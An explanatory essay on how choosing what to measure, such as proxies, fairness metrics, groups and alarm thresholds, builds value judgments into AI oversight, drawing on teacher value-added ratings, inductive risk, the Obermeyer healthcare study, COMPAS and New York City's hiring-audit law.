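# How the choice of what to measure builds value judgments into AI oversight

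## What a proxy is and where values enter a measurement

A proxy is an observable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot observe directly. Social scientists call the unobservable thing, such as intelligence, poverty or the quality of a school, a construct. AI oversight, the work of checking whether an AI system behaves acceptably and stepping in when it does not, depends heavily on proxies. A bank that worries about unfair lending may watch a fairness metric, which is a formula that compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups. A developer who wants a chatbot to behave well may train it on scores from a reward model, a second model that grades the chatbot's outputs. Operators use safety classifiers, which label messages as harmful or acceptable, to decide what to block, log or review. Developers run capability evaluations to find out whether a system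 could cause serious harm, such as by helping someone make a weapon.

Choosing each of these quantities involves value judgments as well as technical ones. Whoever picks the proxy also decides which harms count, whose opinion of those harms counts, and which mistakes the overseer will accept. People often make these decisions without saying so, and sometimes without noticing. The problem is much older than AI, and schools are a simple example.

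### Test scores as a stand-in for good teaching

Many US school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which estimate how much a teacher has added to pupils' academic progress. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, take apart a widely used one, the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) from the software company SAS. Its observable is the change in pupils' scores on standardised tests. Without the subscripts for subject, grade and year, the central assumption is

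$$y_i = \mu + \sum_t w_{it}\,\tau_{it}$$

where $y_i$ is pupil $i$'s test score, $\mu$ is the state or district average, $\tau_{it}$ is the effect of teacher $t$ on that pupil, and $w_{it}$ is the share of the pupil's teaching time that teacher $t$ supplied. The sum runs over the pupil's present and earlier teachers. Every teacher starts at the average and moves away from it as evidence accumulates. The formula has no term for a private tutor, a long illness or a divorce at home, so whatever those do to a score ends up either in the random error or on some teacher's record.

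Value-added models could give teachers odd ratings. Jacobs and Wallach retell two cases from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Sarah Wysocki received a low score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her. Clifford's swing suggests poor reliability, because his scores changed greatly when his teaching probably had not. Wysocki's case raises a doubt about construct validity, which is how well an instrument measures the construct that people say it measures. Two cases are weak evidence against a statistical method, but Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger, whom Jacobs and Wallach cite, found a broader pattern. EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor pupils, non-white pupils, English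 learners and pupils in special education. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that these scores reflect social inequality than that better teachers avoid those schools.

Districts used such scores to allocate resources and decide who kept a job, and schools responded by manipulating the scores and teaching to the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its construct once people or systems optimise for it. Jacobs (2021) quotes the common wording in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*: "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure".

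### From a concept to a number

In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) describe four levels, from an idea to a score, which Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt to generative AI in *Position*. The first is the background concept, which is everything that people understand by a word. Somebody narrows it to an explicit definition. Somebody then builds an instrument from the definition, such as a test, a questionnaire, a classifier, a set of instructions for human raters or a scoring formula. Applying the instrument to cases produces the number. For Clifford, the background concept was "good teaching" in all its senses, the definition was the academic progress that a teacher causes, the instrument was pupils' test scores and a value-added formula, and the numbers were 6 and then 96.

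Wallach and colleagues criticise machine-learning researchers for often jumping from a broad concept straight to the instrument that measures it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, start from high-level definitions of a stereotype and then rely on crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks. The definitions leave open whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, so each worker had to decide. The workers therefore end up defining the construct, and may do so in contradictory ways. A written definition also lets more people take part in the debate, because a policymaker or a member of the group in question can object to a sentence in a definition much more easily than to the workings of a classifier.

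Construct validity is a matter of degree, and it depends on what someone wants to conclude. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, use the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its score is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics at the level of a human expert. The same test is valid enough for one claim and not for the other. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the idea in a line of logic:

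$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The measurement $M$ of a set of models $F$, together with some assumptions $A$, implies the inference $I$. Their procedure is to state $I$, list what $A$ must contain, gather evidence for and against each item, and narrow $I$ to what the evidence supports. In Clifford's first year, $M$ is his score of 6 and $I$ is "this man teaches badly". Some of $A$ can be checked, such as whether the formula separates a teacher's effect from a tutor's. But $A$ must also contain something like "good teaching amounts to raising test scores", which no amount of data about pupils can establish.

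### Arguing about the measure and arguing about the construct

Jacobs and Wallach base their paper on this difference. Two members of a school board might agree that an effective teacher is one who raises pupils' test scores, but disagree about whether EVAAS isolates the teacher's contribution. Better data could settle that disagreement. A colleague who thinks an effective teacher is one whose pupils go on reading after they leave school could accept every figure in the EVAAS report and still reject it as a measure of effective teaching. The first disagreement is about how well a measure captures an agreed construct, while the colleague's objection is about which construct to measure. Jacobs and Wallach call arguments over which construct to measure debates about values. They want people to hold them openly as such, because those most affected by a system often can't follow the argument once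 specialists have turned it into mathematics.

A contested construct is one that informed people define differently because their values differ. Fairness is the standard example. When Angwin and colleagues investigated COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, they called it unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, its maker, called it fair because a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. The two sides defined fairness differently, so each could be right about its own numbers. Jacobs and Wallach treat most of their other examples, including teacher effectiveness, as relatively uncontested. Teacher effectiveness seems more contested than that, since parents and school boards have long argued about what teaching is for.

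The distinction is also hard to apply. Suppose that two instruments for detecting demeaning text disagree, and that their builders started from different definitions. Wallach and colleagues point out that it can then be difficult to know whether the disagreement comes from the definitions, their implementation, or both. Jacobs and Wallach say in a footnote that values play a part in the modelling as well as the definition, and going through the decisions in order makes this clear.

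### Five decisions

Values enter a measurement when its designers choose what to look for. Wallach and colleagues' running example is a test for text that demeans social groups. Its designers must first choose the groups, which might be women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Facts such as how often a system writes about each group or how many users complain can inform the choice, but they can't determine which groups matter most, and choosing some means giving the rest less priority. Measuring risk requires a similar choice. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, consequences for "something that humans value". Under that definition, someone must name the valued thing before anyone can measure the risk.

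Defining what to measure involves value judgments. Designers of the demeaning-text test could define such text by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. Researchers can check how often these patterns occur and how members of the group react to them. A survey can show how many people find it demeaning to call people with disabilities "inspirational", but someone must still decide how many is enough to add it to the list, or whether numbers are the right way to decide. Definitions that look purely technical raise the same problem. To measure how much of its training data a model repeats word for word, a researcher has to choose how long a repeated passage must be, such as 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers can measure how often passages of each length repeat by chance, but a publisher worried about copyright and a developer worried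 about lawsuits may still prefer different minimum lengths.

Choosing which observable to use is mostly a factual matter, because the main question is how closely the observable follows the construct, and for whom it fails to. Some US healthcare systems use models to pick patients for extra-care programmes, and many of these models have used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's needs. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients picked by one such model were Black. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Most people who learn this will call the proxy a mistake, whatever their politics. Values still enter when deciding whom it is acceptable to miss and how much to spend, since every available proxy misses somebody and a better one usually costs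 more.

When the observable is a human rating, the designers also choose the raters. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, who know the linguistic patterns; members of the demeaned groups, who know the experience; and crowdworkers, who are cheap to hire. Designers can't choose among them by accuracy, because measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, and the parties disagree about what that answer is.

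**How to combine cases and groups.** The usual error rate on a test is an average, which Freiesleben and Zezulka write as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

For every example in the evaluation data $D_e$, the function $\ell$ compares the model's answer $f(x_i)$ with the correct label $y_i$, and the formula averages the results, giving each case the same weight. Suppose a test has 900 cases from one group of people and 100 from another, and a system errs on 2% of the first group's cases and 20% of the second's. It makes 18 errors plus 20, for an overall error rate of 3.8%. Averaging the two groups' error rates instead gives 11%. Both figures are correct, and choosing between them means deciding whether the smaller group should count for more than its share of the cases. Combining people's opinions raises the same issue. In the doctoral thesis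 *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) points to a chart that OpenAI published with its InstructGPT model in 2022, in which a single "win rate" replaces a wide range of human preferences.

A threshold is the value of a proxy at which somebody acts, for example when a school district dismisses a teacher or an operator blocks a message. Data can show how many errors of each kind a given threshold will produce, such as how many good teachers will be fired and how many poor ones kept. How bad it is to fire a good teacher compared with keeping a poor one is a value judgment, and philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the last century over who should make it.

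### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. People want a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

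The best-known reply to Rudner came three years later. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. He suggested that they should assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Suppose that tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The probability may be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong answer. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can apply the standard rule of rational choice, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add the results, and take the action with the larger total. Jeffrey illustrates this with a frozen lake. If the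 odds are 4 to 1 that the ice will hold, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, then skating scores 4 − 1 = 3 against 0 for staying ashore. If the soaking is ten times as bad, skating scores 4 − 10 = −6, so it is better to stay ashore even though the ice is just as likely to hold.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is $p$ has accepted the hypothesis that it is $p$, and so has judged the evidence for that hypothesis strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. In theory, neither side clearly wins. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele 2012) argues that critics were right to fault Rudner's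 argument, but that scientists who advise policymakers must still make value judgments.

Jeffrey's reply is harder to defend for a monitor on an AI system than for a laboratory. If a monitor estimates a 0.3 probability that a user is asking for help breaking into a computer network, the message must still be either blocked or let through, and no doctor or vet is there to weigh the consequences. Part of his reply still holds, because a developer could supply only the probability and let each customer set a cut-off. A homework app for children might block at 0.1 and a firm of security researchers at 0.8, which sensibly lets people with different stakes act differently on the same evidence. But somebody still has to set each cut-off in advance, for thousands of messages that nobody will read, and when customers keep the default, the developer has set it. Jeffrey left room for this by allowing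 that a scientist might instead make a separate decision for each use. His reply moves the value judgment to whoever sets the cut-off, which helps oversight mainly if everyone knows who that is.

The 0.3 has a deeper problem. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) shows that scientists trade one kind of error against another long before anyone reaches a verdict. Its best example is a 1978 study by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who dosed rats with dioxins for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and each reading gave a different number of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on the doubtful slides and settled them by majority vote. If a pathologist calls the borderline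 slides harmless, some cancers will be missed and regulators will be too lenient, but calling them malignant will push regulators towards rules that cost industry money for nothing. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved this, because most of the borderline slides came from rats given the higher doses, which left visible damage in the liver.

Any probability that a statistician computes from such slides already reflects someone's preference for one of the two errors over the other. The same is true of the monitor's probabilities if its developers trained it on messages, including borderline ones, that human raters had sorted into harmful and harmless. A follower of Jeffrey could answer that the pathologists should have given a probability for each slide, and the raters one for each message. That would help, and it is feasible to record how raters split. But someone must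 still choose the categories and decide which data are too unreliable to use, and Jeffrey admitted that working with probabilities throughout would be very difficult in practice. Douglas has the stronger argument on this point, at least for monitors trained on people's labels of what is harmful.

### How to recognise a hidden value judgment

As a working test, a number contains a hidden value judgment if people who agree on all the facts could reasonably have chosen differently, and if the report of the result leaves out who chose or why.

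We can use the first question to tell value judgments from errors. Wallach and colleagues describe an audit that finds a bug in which the program leaves one of the linguistic patterns out of the total. No one who knew about the bug would want to keep it, so it is an error. Giving every pattern the same weight in the total is a value judgment, because a reader could well think that likening people to a disease is worse than likening them to furniture.

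The second question separates hidden judgments from open ones. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) presents an automatic method for grading AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The paper calls passing a broken agent "dangerous" and discarding a good sample "merely inefficient". By that ranking the method does well, since it nearly halves the rate of false passes, although it does not significantly improve overall agreement with the correct verdicts. A team that spends a week of laboratory time on every sample might rank the errors the other way round. Because the paper states its value judgment openly, that team can see where it disagrees and judge the method accordingly. Rudner thought that scientific objectivity lay at least partly in being precise about the value judgments that people make in an inquiry.

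The test depends heavily on the word "reasonably", and people will sometimes disagree about whether a disagreement is reasonable. But the harder cases in practice are probably those in which nobody remembers making a choice. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A stricter limit would reduce false alarms but miss more real effects, and a looser one would do the reverse. Douglas observes that researchers usually take the limit from the tradition of their field or the settings of a statistics package, so the limit used in a dioxin study may have been chosen by a programmer who knew nothing about dioxin.

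## Choosing the numbers on a fairness dashboard

A fairness dashboard is a screen or report that shows how an AI system treats different groups of people, usually as percentages with a warning wherever two groups differ too much. Lenders, employers and public agencies use dashboards to watch systems that help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a visit from an inspector. Whoever builds one has to choose which outcome and which groups to compare, which rate ought to be equal, and how large a gap should trigger a warning. These choices can make the same system look fair or unfair.

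### The outcome: cost or illness

The US healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their needs shows how much depends on the choice of outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied data that outsiders rarely see, including a commercial product's scores in live use, the data behind them and what happened to the patients afterwards. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

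The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and doctors were prompted to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers then checked whether Black and white patients with the same score had similar outcomes.

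Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, and Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. Costs were similar despite this difference in health because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain that gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and working hours, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate Black patients' illness, and a dashboard that tracked cost would not have revealed the problem.

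To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They swapped the healthiest white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the disparity but doesn't predict what a repaired product would achieve, because the swaps relied on which illnesses patients turned out to have, information no model has in advance.

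A second experiment is closer to a forecast. The team trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in what they learned to predict. "Avoidable cost" in the table means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all costs found in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions found there | Black share of the top 3% |
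|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the outcome it was trained for and reasonably well on the others. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Someone who thinks the programme exists to save money could defend one of the cost rows, while someone who thinks it exists to treat the sickest people could defend the last. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for the manufacturer because saving money was part of the aim. But they note that such programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises rather than by cutting costs overall, which weakens the case for total cost on factual grounds.

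The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, without changing the inputs or the training method, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Few outcomes are as easy to check as this one. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists other common substitutes: re-arrest for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's review for job performance. Some of these outcomes also depend on the decision that the system informs. A court can observe re-arrest only among defendants it released, and an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked. Re-arrest rates will also be higher in neighbourhoods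 that police watch more closely, even if people there behave the same way as people elsewhere. If a dashboard treats re-arrest as the truth, that difference affects every percentage it shows.

### The groups to compare

A dashboard can compare only groups that somebody has recorded. Obermeyer and colleagues used the race and ethnicity that patients had reported to the hospital. They put anyone who identified as Black in the Black group, and put patients in the white group only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. Angwin and colleagues, who investigated COMPAS for the news organisation ProPublica, used the county sheriff's classifications. The same person could fall into different groups under the two methods.

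Deciding which groups to compare is a larger choice. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that a high score meant the same for Black and white defendants, but it did not mean the same for women and men. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County in Florida, where ProPublica got its data, did not use it. A dashboard using Northpointe's measure would therefore have shown near-equality if it split defendants by race, but a gap of almost 14 points if it split them by sex.

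Comparing groups one characteristic at a time can also hide a gap completely. Suppose an employer considers 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men, and interviews 30, 50, 50 and 30 of them, respectively. Women, men, Black applicants and white applicants each have an interview rate of 40%, but Black women get interviews at only three-fifths the rate of Black men.

Splitting the groups further would reveal this, but it has drawbacks. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the largest difference in base rates (the share of each group that actually has the outcome) never shrinks when an analyst divides people by two characteristics instead of one. The rate for all women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, so it lies between them. Smaller groups also produce noisier percentages.

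*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how a developer can make an unfair model look fair by picking a favourable characteristic or metric to report. Common fairness metrics give conflicting results, which makes it easier to find a favourable one.

### The rate to equalise

Most fairness metrics for yes-or-no decisions compare one of a few rates between groups. Here, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the system flags a person, $Y=1$ means the person is what the system is meant to find (a true case), and $G$ is the person's group, $a$ or $b$.

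- Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$.
- Equal error rates require two things. The false positive rate, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G)$, is the share of people who are not true cases but get flagged anyway, and it must be the same in both groups. So must the false negative rate, $P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, G)$, which is the share of true cases that the system misses.
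- Equal predictive value requires a flag to be right equally often in each group: $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=b)$.

The COMPAS dispute was about which of the last two measures to use. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and in its main analysis ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as a flag. It followed 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants for two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among those who did, it had missed 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias outright. The company based its defence on predictive value, and ProPublica's own figures largely support it on that point: 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. ProPublica replied that Northpointe was taking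 the view of its customers, mainly judges, and that the test looks very different to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' numbers were connected. The argument needs only counting. Take $N$ people with base rate $p$, so that $pN$ of them are true cases. The system catches a share $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ of these, where FNR is the false negative rate, which gives $(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,pN$ correct flags. If PPV is the predictive value, then for each correct flag there are $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

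$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly or misses everyone it should flag. In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a score with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Even a more careful developer could not have fully satisfied both sides, though this doesn't settle which side was right about fairness.

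Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a parallel result for scores rather than flags. They asked for calibration, meaning that among people in either group who get a score of 0.3, 30% turn out to be true cases. They also asked that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and that everyone else does too. Call those two averages $x$ and $y$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $px + (1-p)y = p$, which rearranges to

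$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x)$$

For two groups with different values of $p$, both equations can hold only if $x=1$ and $y=0$. So all three conditions can hold at once only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The metrics also differ in how they respond to bad data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted predictive values but barely changed the error rates on which ProPublica had based its case. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) reports that a model often satisfies calibration without any special effort, and that a developer can fake it by ignoring information. For instance, a lender could give everyone in a poor district that district's average risk. The scores would be right on average, but reliable borrowers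 who lived there would still lose out, much as they did under redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

### One system on four panels

Suppose a city uses a model to flag benefit claims for a fraud check, as Amsterdam did in a pilot. The model screens 1,000 claimants from each of two groups. To keep the arithmetic easy, say half the claims in group A and a quarter of those in group B have something wrong with them. In both groups, the model catches 60% of these claims, and 60% of its flags are correct.

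| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims | 500 | 250 |
| Bad claims flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Good claims flagged | 200 | 100 |
| All claims flagged | 500 | 250 |
| **Panel 1:** predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| **Panel 2:** share of bad claims missed | 40% | 40% |
| **Panel 3:** false positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 100 of 750 = 13.3% |
| **Panel 4:** share of claimants left alone | 50% | 75% |

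Panels 1 and 2 show perfect equality. On panel 3, an honest claimant in group A is three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest claimant in group B. On panel 4, group A's share divided by group B's is 0.67, well below the 0.8 that many organisations use as a minimum.

Each panel is based on a moral view. Equal predictive value is based on the view that a flag should be equally reliable for every group, so that an inspector has no reason to treat flagged claimants from different groups differently. That matters most to the people who act on the flags. The share of bad claims missed is based on the view that people who have done the same wrong should be equally likely to be caught. If the model were looking for patients who need help, the same panel would be based on the view that patients with equal need should have an equal chance of getting it.

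Comparing false positive rates puts the focus on honest claimants, who have done nothing to deserve a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than honest people in the other group. Chouldechova shows that when courts punish flagged defendants more severely, the average difference in sentence equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in rates. If a flag added a year in prison, the COMPAS gap of 21 points would mean about two and a half months more, on average, for Black defendants who were not going to reoffend than for white defendants who were not going to reoffend.

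Panel 4 reflects the view that burdens should fall evenly on the groups whatever their base rates. This view appeals to people who distrust the base rates, perhaps because inspectors have searched harder in group A for years, or who think past injustice caused the difference. Chouldechova considers parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Someone who believes biased policing produces the arrest figures would probably disagree.

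The city could equalise panel 3, but only by making another measure unequal. It could flag 200 more honest claimants in group B, which would bring both false positive rates to 40% and cut predictive value in group B to 33%. Or it could flag far fewer people in group A, keeping the flags 60% correct but catching only 20% of the bad claims there. A more accurate model for group A would be better than either option, if someone could build one. But to match group B's 13.3% while still catching 60% of bad claims, its flags would have to be correct 82% of the time, which would make panel 1 unequal.

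Adding more panels doesn't remove the need to choose. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) prove that no finite list of satisfied criteria can certify that a system is fair. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity between two groups, but groups that match on any fixed number of averages can still differ in a way that a further criterion would detect. The result depends on a strict idea of fairness, under which any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, and few people would object to every such difference. In practice, a short list may capture most of the difference. When Smola and Smola applied the best possible criteria to the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after two criteria was too small to measure. But those criteria were mathematical combinations chosen to capture as much variation as possible, and a manager would struggle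 to explain what either one means.

### The gap that raises an alarm

The minimum of 0.8 comes from US employment law. In 1978 federal agencies adopted guidelines under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. A lower ratio counted as evidence of adverse impact, which an employer could answer by showing that the selection method was related to the job. US policy on this kind of evidence has changed since 2025. The ratio is easy to calculate and doesn't require information about how good the applicants were.

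The four-fifths rule ignores sample size, so an employer who hires three of ten men and two of ten women fails by a single hire. The result also depends on whether the analyst counts the good outcome or the bad one. If a system flags 2% of one group and 6% of another, the second group is flagged three times as often. But the shares not flagged are 98% and 94%, a ratio of 0.96, which passes easily.

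New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, made this ratio the main public measure of bias in hiring software. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so an audit would catch the example of the Black women above. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law. The required ratios also leave out error rates, so they can't show whether a tool rejects good candidates from one group more often than from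 another.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and they need publish nothing if they decide it doesn't, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law or had no such tool. The city agency responsible for enforcement reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to the Comptroller's December 2025 report.

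Missing data can change the result of even a properly conducted audit. The city's rules tell auditors to report how many applicants have no recorded sex or race, but the ratios exclude those applicants. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and 200 in each group leave the question blank. Among those who answered, the tool selects 120 of 300 from one group (40%) and 99 of 300 from the other (33%), a ratio of 0.83. If it also selected 80 of the 200 who didn't answer in the first group but only 40 of the 200 in the second, the true ratio would be 0.70. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Doing so keeps noisy figures out of the summary but leaves the smallest groups without a figure.

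### How teams settle on a metric

Research papers give practitioners little help in interpreting the numbers. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems from 257 computing papers, and 367 of the measures concerned fairness. Only 27% of the 791 came with an explicit criterion for judging the result, and few of those came with any discussion of where to set a threshold. Most of the stated criteria required some form of parity, which real systems rarely achieve. Rismani and colleagues say that practitioners therefore fall back on their own judgement or on the four-fifths rule. They also cite earlier research suggesting that convenience, precedent and the available tools often determine what people measure. Their count covers published papers rather than working dashboards, so it is better evidence of what practitioners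 can draw on than of what they do in practice.

Software defaults fill some of the gap. Aequitas, an open-source audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, by default counts a group as fairly treated if its rate is between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. It applies that range to selection rates and to error measures such as false positive rates, although the agencies that wrote the four-fifths rule meant it only for selection rates. Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, includes a routine called ThresholdOptimizer that adjusts a model's cut-offs for each group and by default aims for demographic parity. Both toolkits let users change these settings, but a team that uses the defaults without checking them adopts someone else's view of fairness.

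The philosopher Ricky Mouser thinks this happens throughout the field. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Mouser argues that some fairness metrics became popular for "(essentially) socially random reasons". On Mouser's account, researchers quickly search for the best-known papers, copy their metrics and try to beat their scores, so the terms of the discussion are already set by the time an ethicist or regulator gets involved. Mouser does not count how often this happens, but the argument fits what Rismani and colleagues found, and it gives a reason to treat a metric's popularity as weak evidence that it suits a particular use.

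Explaining a deliberate choice of fairness measure takes little more than a sentence. Obermeyer and colleagues knew that there were several incompatible definitions of bias. They explained that they compared patients with equal scores because the hospital used the scores to direct help to people with complex health needs, so any reader who disagrees can see exactly where.

### Whether small gaps make the conflict go away

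Many practitioners would object that all this matters only to someone who insists on exact equality. Bell and colleagues calculate that if an organisation tolerates gaps of up to five percentage points in false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value, a large set of possible models satisfies all three, even when base rates differ by almost 20 points. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets as evidence that the impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs people face in practice.

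The objection is partly right. If ProPublica's base rates and the predictive values of 63% and 59% stay the same, Chouldechova's identity allows a version of COMPAS that catches 40% of Black reoffenders and 45% of white ones, with false positive rates of roughly 25% and 20%. Every gap between the groups is then within five points. But this version misses more than half of the reoffenders in both groups, whereas the real one missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones.

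It may not be possible to build that version. Bell and colleagues tested their claim on five real datasets by using an optimiser to search for a list of people that met all the fairness limits even though at least 30% of those on it were wrongly selected. But the optimiser was given everyone's true outcome. A model that has to predict from the information available at the time may not be able to produce such a list. In the COMPAS case, a court could catch fewer Black reoffenders by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants. But the flags on Black defendants would then probably be right more often, which would reopen the gap in predictive value. Many people would also object to separate cut-offs by race.

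Even the optimiser sometimes found no acceptable list. It failed for a German exam in Ukraine when the researchers compared rural and urban pupils, whose base rates were 27% and 9%, and for a Ukrainian exam when they compared girls and boys, at 4% and 11%. The girls' and boys' base rates differed by only a few points, so a small difference doesn't guarantee an acceptable list when the outcome is rare.

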